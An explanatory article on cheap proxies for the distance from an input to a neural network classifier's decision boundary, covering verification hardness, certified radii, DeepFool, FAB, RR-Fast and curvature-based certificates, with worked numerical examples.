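# Cheap estimates of the distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary, and how well they track certified robustness

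## What is the distance to the decision boundary, and why is it costly to compute?

The distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the classifier's prediction. Any smaller change leaves the prediction the same, so the distance measures how robust the classifier is at that input. If a photograph is close to the boundary, a change too small for a viewer to notice can flip its predicted label. Researchers call a change chosen to flip the label an adversarial perturbation. They also call the boundary distance the minimal adversarial perturbation, input margin, robust radius or critical epsilon.

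Most evaluations of robustness report the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of fixed strength. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that this figure describes the network in general and doesn't show whether a particular image is fragile. Someone who runs a diagnostic or driving system would want to know that for each decision, in real time. The distance to the decision boundary would show how fragile each input is, but no one can compute it exactly for large networks in a useful amount of time. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are numbers that take little compute and are used in place of the distance, with no guarantee that they track it.

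### Logits, boundary and distance

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A further step turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class, ŷ(x), is the one with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the boundary is a folded surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

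Write δ for a perturbation, a list of n numbers added to the input, and ‖δ‖ for its size. The boundary distance is

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) },

where "inf" denotes the greatest lower bound of the sizes in the set. An equivalent definition runs through robustness at a fixed budget ε (epsilon): d(x) is the largest ε for which no perturbation smaller than ε changes the prediction. An input counts as robust at ε if its boundary distance is greater than ε.

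The definition varies slightly between papers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, require x + δ to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This rules out some perturbations, so the distance can be longer but never shorter. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measure the distance to the nearest input that does not receive the true label, so a misclassified input has a distance of zero. For correctly classified inputs, their definition matches the formula above.

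The size of δ depends on the norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes (straight-line length), and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which lie between 0 and 1, are raised by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. This change has size 0.004 in the l-infinity norm, 0.22 in l2 and 12 in l1. Changing just one value by 0.5 has size 0.5 in all three norms. The overall brightening is therefore more than a hundred times smaller than the single-value change in the l-infinity norm, but 24 times larger in the l1 norm. A network can be robust in one norm and not in another, so a boundary distance means little unless the norm is stated. Ngnawé and colleagues describe l-infinity as the most common choice. A common l-infinity limit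 on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows every value to move by up to eight grey levels at once.

### Why exact computation is hard

If the logits were linear functions of the input, computing the distance to the boundary with each rival class would take a single division. Many neural networks are instead piecewise linear. Their basic unit, the ReLU, passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network is linear as long as each unit stays either on or off. The input space therefore divides into cells, each with its own linear function and its own flat piece of boundary, and the piece closest to the input may be in any of the surrounding cells. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Most of these patterns correspond to no input, but a program has to work out which ones.

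The regions where the label changes can also form several separate pockets around an input. This makes the minimisation non-convex, so a search that moves downhill may end in a distant pocket and miss a closer one. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) describes the standard exact formulation for ReLU networks in the l1 and l-infinity norms as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole values, which here record the state of the units. Solvers can find the global optimum, but the running time scales poorly with the size of the network. The formulation is unavailable for networks with smooth activation functions.

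Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will remove the difficulty. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that proving linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that the problem remains NP-complete in the special case at issue here, deciding whether an l-infinity perturbation within a budget changes the label, and extends the result to other lp norms. The opposite task, proving that no such perturbation exists, is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed perturbation by running the network once, but no comparably short check is known in general for the claim that none exists.

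Approximating the distance is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers algorithms that compute a proven lower bound on the l1 distance and guarantee that the true distance is at most some factor times that bound. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is roughly 9, so the theorem applies even to quite loose guarantees.

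These results cover only the worst case. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), for example, considers the related problem of finding the perturbation that raises a network's loss the most, and proves that for a given architecture, some weights make this problem NP-hard. Training may or may not produce such weights, so the difficulty for real networks has to be measured by experiment. An annual competition provides much of that evidence.

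### What verifiers can do in 2025 and 2026

A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and an unwanted outcome. For robustness, the region contains every input within ε of x, and the unwanted outcome is another class getting the top score. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes branch and bound, the method behind most current tools. The program first computes, layer by layer, bounds on each unit's value that hold throughout the region. If these bounds exclude the unwanted outcome, the region is safe. Otherwise, the program picks a unit that could still be either on or off and treats the two states as separate cases. Each case has tighter bounds, and the program splits it again if necessary. It stops when it finds a concrete counterexample or has excluded the unwanted outcome in every case.

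A verifier of this kind is complete, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the input robust at ε or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier computes bounds without an exhaustive search and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Neither kind returns a distance directly, so an analyst has to repeat the query at different values of ε to find where the answer changes. Halving the starting interval ten times narrows it by a factor of 1,024 but takes ten queries per image. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of the duplicated work by carrying over combinations of unit states that an earlier query ruled out, with speedups of up to 1.9 times across the three verification tasks they tried.

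Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well the tools now perform on networks of different sizes. The small ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft, have five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 186 queries on them, with a limit of about two minutes per query. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, trained on the 100-class collection CIFAR-100, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries with a limit of 100 seconds each. That test excluded images that a simple bound computation could already prove robust, so the tools would settle a larger share of queries on ordinary images. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but its set contains only 18 queries, and some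 of them perturb a single pixel. The vision transformers tested have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Researchers trained six convolutional networks specifically to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 ran out of time. The rate was 1.3% for two of the networks and 14.3% for the worst, a wide CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget ε of 2/255. That network's unfinished queries alone would take more than 16 days if run one after another, and each query tested only one ε. Networks trained in the ordinary way are even harder to verify, and Croce and Hein call the exact computation prohibitive for large ones.

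Verifiers have improved from year to year, but this picture has not changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports the same tool in first place on the same choice of hardware, and the leading method in both years was branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors. The CIFAR-100 networks date from the 2022 competition. In 2026, a deliberately minimal entry that tried a standard attack and then an incomplete verifier settled 1,551 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. A good share of queries are therefore easy, and the heavy computation goes into the rest.

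Rounding also limits how precisely the distance can be determined, no matter how much computation is used. Two implementations of the same network can round differently, and Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may change class depending on the software that runs the network. At that scale, the distance depends on the implementation as well as the weights.

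### Bounds on either side

Where the exact distance is out of reach, one can often enclose it. Any search that succeeds in changing the label has found a perturbation of some size, and the boundary can be no further away than that. The smallest such size is the attack distance, an upper bound. From the other side, a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the label gives a certified radius, a lower bound. For one classifier, one input and one norm,

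certified radius ≤ boundary distance ≤ attack distance.

Either bound can be loose. Croce and Hein, who designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack to find the smallest possible perturbation, found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated its size. Certified radii tend to underestimate the distance, because a proof usually allows for output changes that cannot happen. Massena and colleagues give the example of a certificate based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the network's output can change. It allows for every output change of a certain size, including changes that no permitted input could produce. They distinguish three common sources of certified radii: formal verification, networks built with a small Lipschitz constant, and randomised smoothing. A smoothing certificate holds with high probability, and only for a classifier that takes a majority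 vote over noisy copies of the input, so it does not bound the original network's distance to the boundary.

Entesari and colleagues define the certification gap at a given ε as the share of correctly classified inputs whose certified radius is at most ε and whose upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary is at least ε. For these inputs, the two bounds don't show whether the classification is robust at ε.

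A proxy can fall below the certified radius, above the attack distance, or between the two. Suppose that for some image the certified radius is 2/255 and the attack distance is 6/255. A proxy of 1/255 is then too small, and a proxy of 9/255 is too large. A proxy of 4/255 could err in either direction, and the user cannot determine which from how it was computed. Users usually have only the proxy, so they cannot tell which of the three cases they are in.

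### What the proxies cost

The natural unit of computation is a pass through the network. A forward pass computes the logits of one input. A backward pass computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the input increases a score fastest, and the rate of that increase. It takes the same order of computation as a forward pass.

The proxies that take the least compute need only the forward pass that produces the prediction. The simplest is the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. Ngnawé and colleagues use the same pass for a learned predictor, which they train on the network's internal features for cases where the logit margin does poorly. The linearised distance, which treats the logits as linear around the input, also needs one backward pass, or one for each rival class.

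The next methods in order of computation are short searches that recompute the gradient after each step. DeepFool, an early example, moves toward the boundary in a few iterations without minimizing the final distance from the original input, so Croce and Hein call it very fast but low in quality. Their own attack, FAB, uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each run, so a run of 100 iterations takes 203 forward and 100 backward passes. The distance from the input to the point a search finds is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary if the search has crossed it, and only an estimate otherwise.

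Sampling methods need the most computation, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether an estimate carries a guarantee. Some methods measure how steeply the logits change at many random points near the input, others count votes over noisy copies, and either kind may need thousands of passes through the network. In semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method that used 153,600 noisy samples and took 1,204 seconds to produce a probabilistic certificate for one street scene. Their own certificate takes less than 0.1 seconds on an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because the network is designed to have a limited Lipschitz constant.

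### What it means for a proxy to track the distance

Saying that a proxy "tracks" the boundary distance can mean three things. Its value may approximate the distance, so that it is about 3/255 when the distance is 3/255. It may rank inputs correctly, with larger values for inputs further from the boundary. Or it may only be that some cut-off value separates the inputs that are robust at ε from those that are not.

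A proxy that always equals twice the distance ranks inputs perfectly, even though its values are badly wrong. Whether it correctly identifies which inputs are robust at radius ε depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 2ε gives no errors, but a cut-off of ε wrongly passes every input whose distance lies between ε/2 and ε. The logit margin cannot give the size of the distance even in principle, because multiplying all logits by ten multiplies the margin by ten without moving the boundary.

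Ngnawé and colleagues prove that if the logit margin puts all inputs in the same order as the boundary distance, a property they call margin consistency, then for every ε some cut-off on the margin perfectly separates robust from non-robust inputs. Conversely, if such a cut-off exists for every ε, the margin is consistent. A cut-off that works at a single ε doesn't establish margin consistency, because the inputs on each side of it may still be out of order. The theorem also doesn't provide the cut-off, and finding it requires a set of inputs whose distances have already been measured.

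Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how closely two quantities agree in the way they order inputs. It is the number of pairs of inputs that both quantities put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if four inputs have distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and margins 2, 1, 5 and 6, only the two nearest inputs are reversed among the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for identical order.

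The usual measure for thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust input has a lower margin than a randomly chosen robust one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At ε = 2, the inputs with distances 1 and 2 are non-robust. Their margins, 2 and 1, are both lower than the robust inputs' margins of 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 1 even though τ is 0.67. At ε = 1, only one input is non-robust. Its margin of 2 is lower than two of the other three margins, so the AUROC drops to 0.67.

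The AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that no one would use. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is closer to practice. It is the share of robust inputs that the detector flags when the cut-off is set to flag 95% of the non-robust inputs. In the example with ε = 1, flagging the one non-robust input requires flagging every input with a margin up to 2. That includes one of the three robust inputs, so the false-positive rate is 33%. At the same rate, a test set with 6,000 robust images would produce 2,000 false alarms.

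All these measures need a reference distance, and for large networks this is normally the distance found by an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the FAB attack on 10,000 test images with no limit on perturbation size. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with distances above 8/255 to the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for the CIFAR-100 networks. The agreement is close, but both methods can miss the same nearby boundary, so their failure to change an image's classification doesn't prove that the network is robust at that image.

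The measures also require inputs whose distances differ meaningfully. Ordinary networks rarely provide them, because an attack at common budgets can change the network's prediction on nearly every image. Most of the experiments therefore use adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs that an attack has perturbed within a set budget to raise the network's loss. This training tends to move the boundary away from many inputs, but it does not guarantee that any particular input is robust. The result is a mixture of robust and non-robust inputs, which gives a proxy a difference to detect.

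## How is the distance estimated from a single gradient?

If a classifier's logits are linear functions of the input, a short formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary. The linearised distance, the main gradient-based proxy, applies this formula to a neural network as if the logits kept changing at the rate measured at the input. Attacks such as DeepFool and FAB repeat the calculation at successive points until they cross the boundary. Two recent algorithms reduce the problem to a search along one direction.

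### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a classifier with two classes, let f(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other. The decision boundary is where f is zero. Suppose f(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of n weights, b is a constant, and w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient of f is then w at every input. A perturbation δ changes f by w · δ, so it moves x to the boundary if w · δ = −f(x).

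Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖′ ‖δ‖.

Here ‖w‖′ is the dual of the norm used for δ. The dual of an lp norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary has |w · δ| = f(x), so its size is at least f(x)/‖w‖′. In every lp norm some perturbation attains this minimum, and therefore

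d(x) = f(x) / ‖w‖′.

The geometry is older than research on adversarial perturbations. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) states the formula above for linear classifiers.

Suppose the score difference is 10 and the gradient is (3, 4).

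| Norm for δ | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| l1 | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score difference by 10. The l2 perturbation is parallel to the gradient, the l-infinity perturbation changes both entries by the same amount, and the l1 perturbation changes only the entry with the larger weight.

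The three distances differ much more when the input has many entries. If all 3,072 weights of a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images had the same size, the l1 distance would be 55 times the l2 distance and 3,072 times the l-infinity distance. Kulynych and colleagues applied the formula to a linear classifier that detects automated Twitter accounts and found average distances of 0.059 in l-infinity, 0.52 in l2 and 2.18 in l1.

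### From a linear classifier to a network

Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k and c for the predicted class. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the lead of c over a rival k near x by

z_c(x + δ) − z_k(x + δ) ≈ z_c(x) − z_k(x) + (∇z_c(x) − ∇z_k(x)) · δ,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the size of the perturbation that brings it to zero. Each rival has its own approximate boundary, and crossing the nearest one is enough to change the prediction. The linearised distance is therefore the minimum over all rivals:

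d_lin(x) = min over k ≠ c of [z_c(x) − z_k(x)] / ‖∇z_c(x) − ∇z_k(x)‖′.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) uses the plane tangent to the boundary between two classes to derive the l2 version for that pair. Croce and Hein use the general version in their FAB attack.

For a ReLU network, the linearised distance is exact if every point within that distance of x lies in the same linear cell as x. Otherwise it can be too small or too large, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that it was usually too small on the networks tested, while Kulynych and colleagues warn that it can also be too large.

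Unlike the logit margin, the linearised distance does not change when the logits are rescaled. If every logit grows tenfold, the logit differences and their gradients both grow tenfold, and the factor cancels. Adding the same constant to every logit also has no effect, because only differences enter the formula. *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space* noted the invariance to rescaling for a similar linear approximation in 2002.

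The invariance depends on using logits. *FaiR-N* (2020), which trains fairer and more robust classifiers for tabular data, starts from the same formula but applies it to the probabilities that softmax computes from the logits. (Its training method replaces the formula with a simpler one, because training on the gradient term requires second derivatives.) With two classes and a logit margin of m, a short calculation shows that using probabilities multiplies the estimate by sinh(m)/m, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This factor is about 3.3 for a margin of 3 and about 1,100 for a margin of 10. Both versions linearise a function that is zero on the decision boundary, but the difference between the probabilities flattens out as the network becomes more confident, so its gradient shrinks and the estimate grows.

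### Why every rival matters, and what that costs

The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up, even though the runner-up has the smallest score difference. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and the gradient of the difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has an l2 norm of 0.5. The estimated distance to its boundary is then 2/0.5 = 4. If a third class trails by 5 with a gradient of (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, the estimated distance to its boundary is 5/5 = 1, because its score difference shrinks ten times as fast.

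The nearest rival can also change with the norm. In the table's example, with a score difference of 10 and a gradient of (3, 4), the distance is 2 in l2 and 2.5 in l1. Another rival with the same score difference and a gradient of (0, 4.5) is at a distance of 2.22 in both norms, so it is further away than the first in l2 but nearer in l1.

An exact minimum therefore needs the gradient of every logit. For a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these gradients contain about 150 million numbers and take up 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Croce and Hein count computing them all as one backward pass, but note that it takes more computation and memory as the number of classes grows.

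Considering fewer rival classes reduces the computation. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test as a setting of its DeepFool implementation. Croce and Hein propose a targeted version of FAB that considers one rival per run, starting with the runner-up, and so needs the gradient of only one score difference. Leaving out rivals can raise the linearised distance but never lower it, because the minimum is taken over fewer classes. The effect is less predictable for an attack that takes many steps. Targeted FAB with the ten highest-scoring classes almost always outperformed the full version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the full version was almost always better on the MNIST handwritten digits.

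### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) corrects the linear approximation by recomputing it after each step. At each point, the algorithm computes all the logits and their gradients, uses them to calculate the linearised distance to each rival class's boundary, and moves to the nearest point on the closest approximate boundary. It repeats this until the predicted class changes. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. With two classes, the algorithm is a form of Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function.

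For example, an input (u, v) might have a score difference of u² + 4v² − 4. The decision boundary is the ellipse where this is zero, and the label changes inside it. At the starting point (3, 2), the score difference is 21 and its gradient is (6, 16), so the linearised l2 distance is 21/17.09, or 1.23. DeepFool moves that far, to (2.57, 0.85), where the score difference is still 5.48. The next three steps reduce the score difference to 1.21, 0.10 and 0.001. The algorithm is then at (1.96, 0.20), which is 2.08 from the starting point.

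The score difference is tiny but still positive, so the label has not changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often converges to the boundary without crossing it, so they lengthen the total perturbation by 2%. In the example, this gives a perturbation of size 2.12, which changes the label.

The true distance in the example is 1.96, so the single linear step underestimated it and DeepFool overestimated it. DeepFool overestimates because each step moves from the current point towards the boundary without minimizing the distance from the original input. The shortest perturbation would meet the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbation in the example is 37 degrees off. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that the repeated steps converge to the boundary under certain conditions, but not necessarily at a right angle. The paper's attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection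 that turns the perturbation towards a right angle with the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also state that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool was nevertheless a large improvement when it appeared. On a CIFAR-10 network and a 2015 laptop, it took 1.1 seconds per image, and its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 norm. An earlier method that solved a series of optimisation problems took more than 50 seconds and averaged 2.4%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, took 0.18 seconds but averaged 12%. The 12% comes from a step size large enough to change the label on 90% of the images, so it overstates the perturbation many of them needed.

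For other norms, DeepFool uses the corresponding dual norm to choose the nearest rival class, and it steps in a different direction. In l-infinity, it changes every entry of the input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

### When an iterated estimate becomes an upper bound

As with any search, the length of DeepFool's perturbation is an attack distance, and therefore an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, only if the network labels the perturbed input differently from the original. If the definition of distance allows only valid images, the perturbed input must also be a valid image.

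DeepFool, as described in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), stops when the label changes or when it reaches its iteration limit. If it reaches the limit before the label changes, the perturbation gives no bound on the distance to the boundary. A program that clips the perturbed input to the valid range has to run the network again afterwards to check the label, because clipping can move the input back across the boundary.

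How often an attack fails depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack implementations, tested several versions of DeepFool in l2. On one model, the original code changed the label on 96.3% of the images, while the version in the ART library changed it on 78.1%. Averaging the distance over only the successful runs leaves out the images on which the attack failed, which may well be the most robust ones.

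### FAB

FAB begins with the same linear step as DeepFool but keeps returning towards the original input. Croce and Hein begin each run at or near that input and repeat the following steps, usually 100 times:

1. Linearise the logits at the current point and choose the rival whose approximate boundary is closest.
2. Find the point on that boundary closest to the current point, and separately the point on it closest to the original input, considering only valid images.
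3. Take a weighted average of the two points, and go slightly beyond it to make a crossing more likely.
4. If the label has changed, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then move back 10% of the way to the original input and continue from there.

The projection in step 2 accounts for the valid range. DeepFool ignores this range and clips the result afterward, so a pixel at 0.95 that should rise by 0.2 stops at 1, and the clipped image falls short of the approximate boundary. FAB spreads the remaining change over other pixels while keeping the total perturbation as small as possible. If no valid image lies on the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to it. The projection takes about as long as sorting the entries of the input.

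In step 3, the projection of the original input gets a weight of a/(a + b), where a is the current point's distance to the approximate boundary and b is the original input's distance. The weight is capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it is small when the current point is already close to the boundary. The linear approximation is accurate near the point where FAB computed it, but it may not hold as far away as the original input.

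In the ellipse example, DeepFool crossed the boundary at a distance of 2.12. Moving back 10% of the way and applying FAB's steps once, without restricting the input to a valid range, gives a crossing at 2.02, closer to the true distance of 1.96.

After the last iteration, FAB refines its best result along the straight line to the original input. It estimates where the two classes' scores tie by assuming that their difference changes linearly along the line. If the new class leads by 1 at the perturbed input and trails by 9 at the original, the estimated tie is a tenth of the way from the perturbed input to the original. FAB runs the network at that point, uses it to replace the end of the line on the same side of the boundary, and does this three times. It can also restart from random points whose distance from the original input is half the size of the best perturbation found so far.

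FAB's extra steps find smaller perturbations than DeepFool does. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average l-infinity perturbation was 0.032 for DeepFool and 0.024 for FAB, or about 8.2/255 and 6.1/255. At the common limit of 8/255, DeepFool left 32.9% of 1,000 test images correctly classified, while a single run of FAB left 23.8%. On an MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations but attacked in l2, the average was 4.95 for DeepFool and 1.12 for FAB. With perturbations of up to 2, DeepFool left 91.6% of the images correctly classified, while FAB with 100 restarts left 0.2%. DeepFool's distances on that network were valid upper bounds but too large to be useful estimates.

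*AttackBench* shows how much computation the improvement takes. It scores an attack out of 100 by how close its perturbations are to the smallest ones found by any attack in the comparison. On the model where DeepFool's original code succeeded on 96.3% of the images, that code scored 67.2 with 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while FAB's original code scored 96.8 with 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes.

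### RR-BS and RR-Fast

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, needed a distance estimate fast enough to use with every prediction. They use it to flag images that a network has probably misclassified, since these tend to lie closer to the boundary. Their two algorithms, RR-BS and RR-Fast, measure distance in l-infinity and search in only one direction, which they choose with a single backward pass:

s(x) = sign(∇L(x, c)).

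Here L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the predicted class c. Moving along s changes every entry of the input by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes its direction the same way, but normally uses the true class instead of the predicted one.

RR-BS, the slower algorithm, looks for the point along this direction where the label changes. It doubles the step until the network predicts another class, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest step known to keep the label and the smallest known to change it. Yan and Weng allow 25 forward passes in total. If doubling takes five of them, 19 remain for halving, enough to narrow the interval by a factor of more than 500,000. The smallest step found to change the prediction is an attack distance. It can be much larger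 than the boundary distance, because a closer part of the boundary may lie in another direction.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a calculation. It needs the rate at which each logit changes along s, and computing these rates exactly by backward passes would take one pass per class. It instead runs the network once more, at a small step α = 0.01, and estimates all the rates at once:

rate of class k ≈ [z_k(x + αs) − z_k(x)] / α.

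If each logit keeps changing at its estimated rate, rival k draws level with the predicted class at

t_k = [z_c(x) − z_k(x)] / [rate of k − rate of c].

RR-Fast ignores rivals with a negative denominator, since they are falling further behind, and returns the smallest remaining t_k. (Yan and Weng's printed formula reverses the denominator's sign, which would keep only the rivals that are falling behind.) *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the exact equation for a crossing along a fixed direction. The equation has the same denominator, with exact derivatives as the rates, but its numerator also includes the errors of the linear approximation for the two classes, which RR-Fast leaves out.

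For example, suppose three classes have logits of 10, 8 and 5 at the input, and 9.5, 8.1 and 6.5 after a step of 0.01. The logits change at rates of −50, 10 and 150 per unit of distance. At these rates, the runner-up would match the first class's logit at a distance of 2/60, or 0.033, and the third class would match it at 5/200, or 0.025. RR-Fast returns the smaller distance, 0.025. Like the linearised distance, it can select a class other than the runner-up, but it needs only one backward and two forward passes, whatever the number of classes.

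Hölder's inequality also shows that, in the linear approximation, no step of l-infinity size t can close the gap to a rival faster than the step that defines the linearised distance. With exact rates, RR-Fast's value is therefore never below the l-infinity linearised distance. With two classes the values are equal, because the loss gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the score difference. With more classes, the loss gradient is an average over all the rivals, weighted by their probabilities, and may not point straight at the closest boundary. Rescaling the logits changes those weights and can change the direction, so Yan and Weng keep one setting to tune, the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax.

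The step of 0.01 is large compared with some of the distances. On one of the paper's standard CIFAR-10 networks, the median distance for correctly classified images was about 0.0009. For at least half of these images, the second forward pass was therefore run at a point more than ten times as far away as the estimated boundary, and the rates were averages over that longer stretch rather than slopes at the input. RR-Fast also never runs the network at the crossing point it calculates, so its result is an estimate without a guarantee, unlike the result of a successful RR-BS search.

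Yan and Weng measured the speeds on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, WideResNet-28, and two NVIDIA RTX A5000 GPUs. FAB processed 17.7 images per second, RR-BS 59.6 and RR-Fast 824.7. From these speeds, they report that RR-BS is 3.37 times as fast as FAB and RR-Fast 46.5 times as fast. A confidence score based on the highest softmax probability reached 952.4 images per second.

DeepFool processed only 6.0 images per second, which is surprising given that Croce and Hein call it much faster than FAB. The implementation may be the reason. In *AttackBench*, the ART version of DeepFool used 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes, while the original code used 4 and 24.

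The faster methods were nearly as good as FAB at the task Yan and Weng intended them for, separating misclassified from correctly classified images. The AUROC was 0.957 for RR-Fast, 0.959 for RR-BS and 0.963 for FAB. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the images, so these figures do not measure how accurate the distances are.

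## How large can the error of the gradient estimate be?

When a network's scores are nonlinear, the linearised distance (a score difference divided by the norm of its gradient) can be too large or too small, depending on how the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. For networks with smooth activation functions, a bound on that change gives a certified radius. ReLU networks need separate treatment because their gradients are constant within each linear region and jump at its edges.

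### Two examples

Take an input with two entries, x₁ and x₂, both zero, and measure distances in l2. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by

f(x) = 3 − x₁ − x₂².

At the origin, f is 3 and its gradient is (−1, 0), which has norm 1, so the linearised distance is 3. The x₂² term has no effect on this estimate because its slope at the origin is zero. The boundary is the parabola x₁ = 3 − x₂², and the squared distance from the origin to a point on it is (3 − x₂²)² + x₂². This is smallest when x₂² = 2.5, where it equals 2.75. The true distance is therefore √2.75, or about 1.66, so the estimate is 81% too large.

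Now suppose the lead is

f(x) = 3 − x₁ + x₁²/16.

The score difference and the gradient at the origin are the same as before, so the estimate is again 3. This time the slope flattens as x₁ grows, and f first reaches zero at x₁ = 4. The true distance is 4, so the estimate is 25% too small. Any formula that uses only the score difference and its gradient at the input gives the same result in both cases.

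The first function is concave (curves only downwards), so it lies on or below its linear approximation and reaches zero no later than the approximation does. The linearised distance is therefore an upper bound on the true distance for such functions. The second function is convex (curves only upwards), which makes the linearised distance a lower bound. A network's score differences can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the linearised distance is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound.

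### A certified radius from a limit on curvature

The second derivatives of f form a matrix called the Hessian. Its spectral norm is the fastest rate, over all directions, at which the gradient changes per unit of distance. Suppose this norm is at most M. Write m for the score difference at the input and g for the l2 norm of its gradient there. A perturbation of size r can lower f by at most gr through the gradient at the input. After a distance s, the gradient has changed by at most Ms, and summing these changes from 0 to r gives a further loss of at most Mr²/2. Therefore

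f(x + δ) ≥ m − gr − Mr²/2.

The rival cannot overtake the predicted class while the right-hand side is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Mm)) / M.

If there are several rival classes, r is computed for each one, and the certified radius is the smallest of these values. Entesari and colleagues prove the formula for any lp norm, using the dual norm for the gradient and a matching measure of curvature.

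In the first example, M is 2 and the formula gives a radius of (−1 + √13)/2, or 1.30, below the true distance of 1.66. In the second, M is 1/8 and the radius is 2.58, below the true distance of 4.

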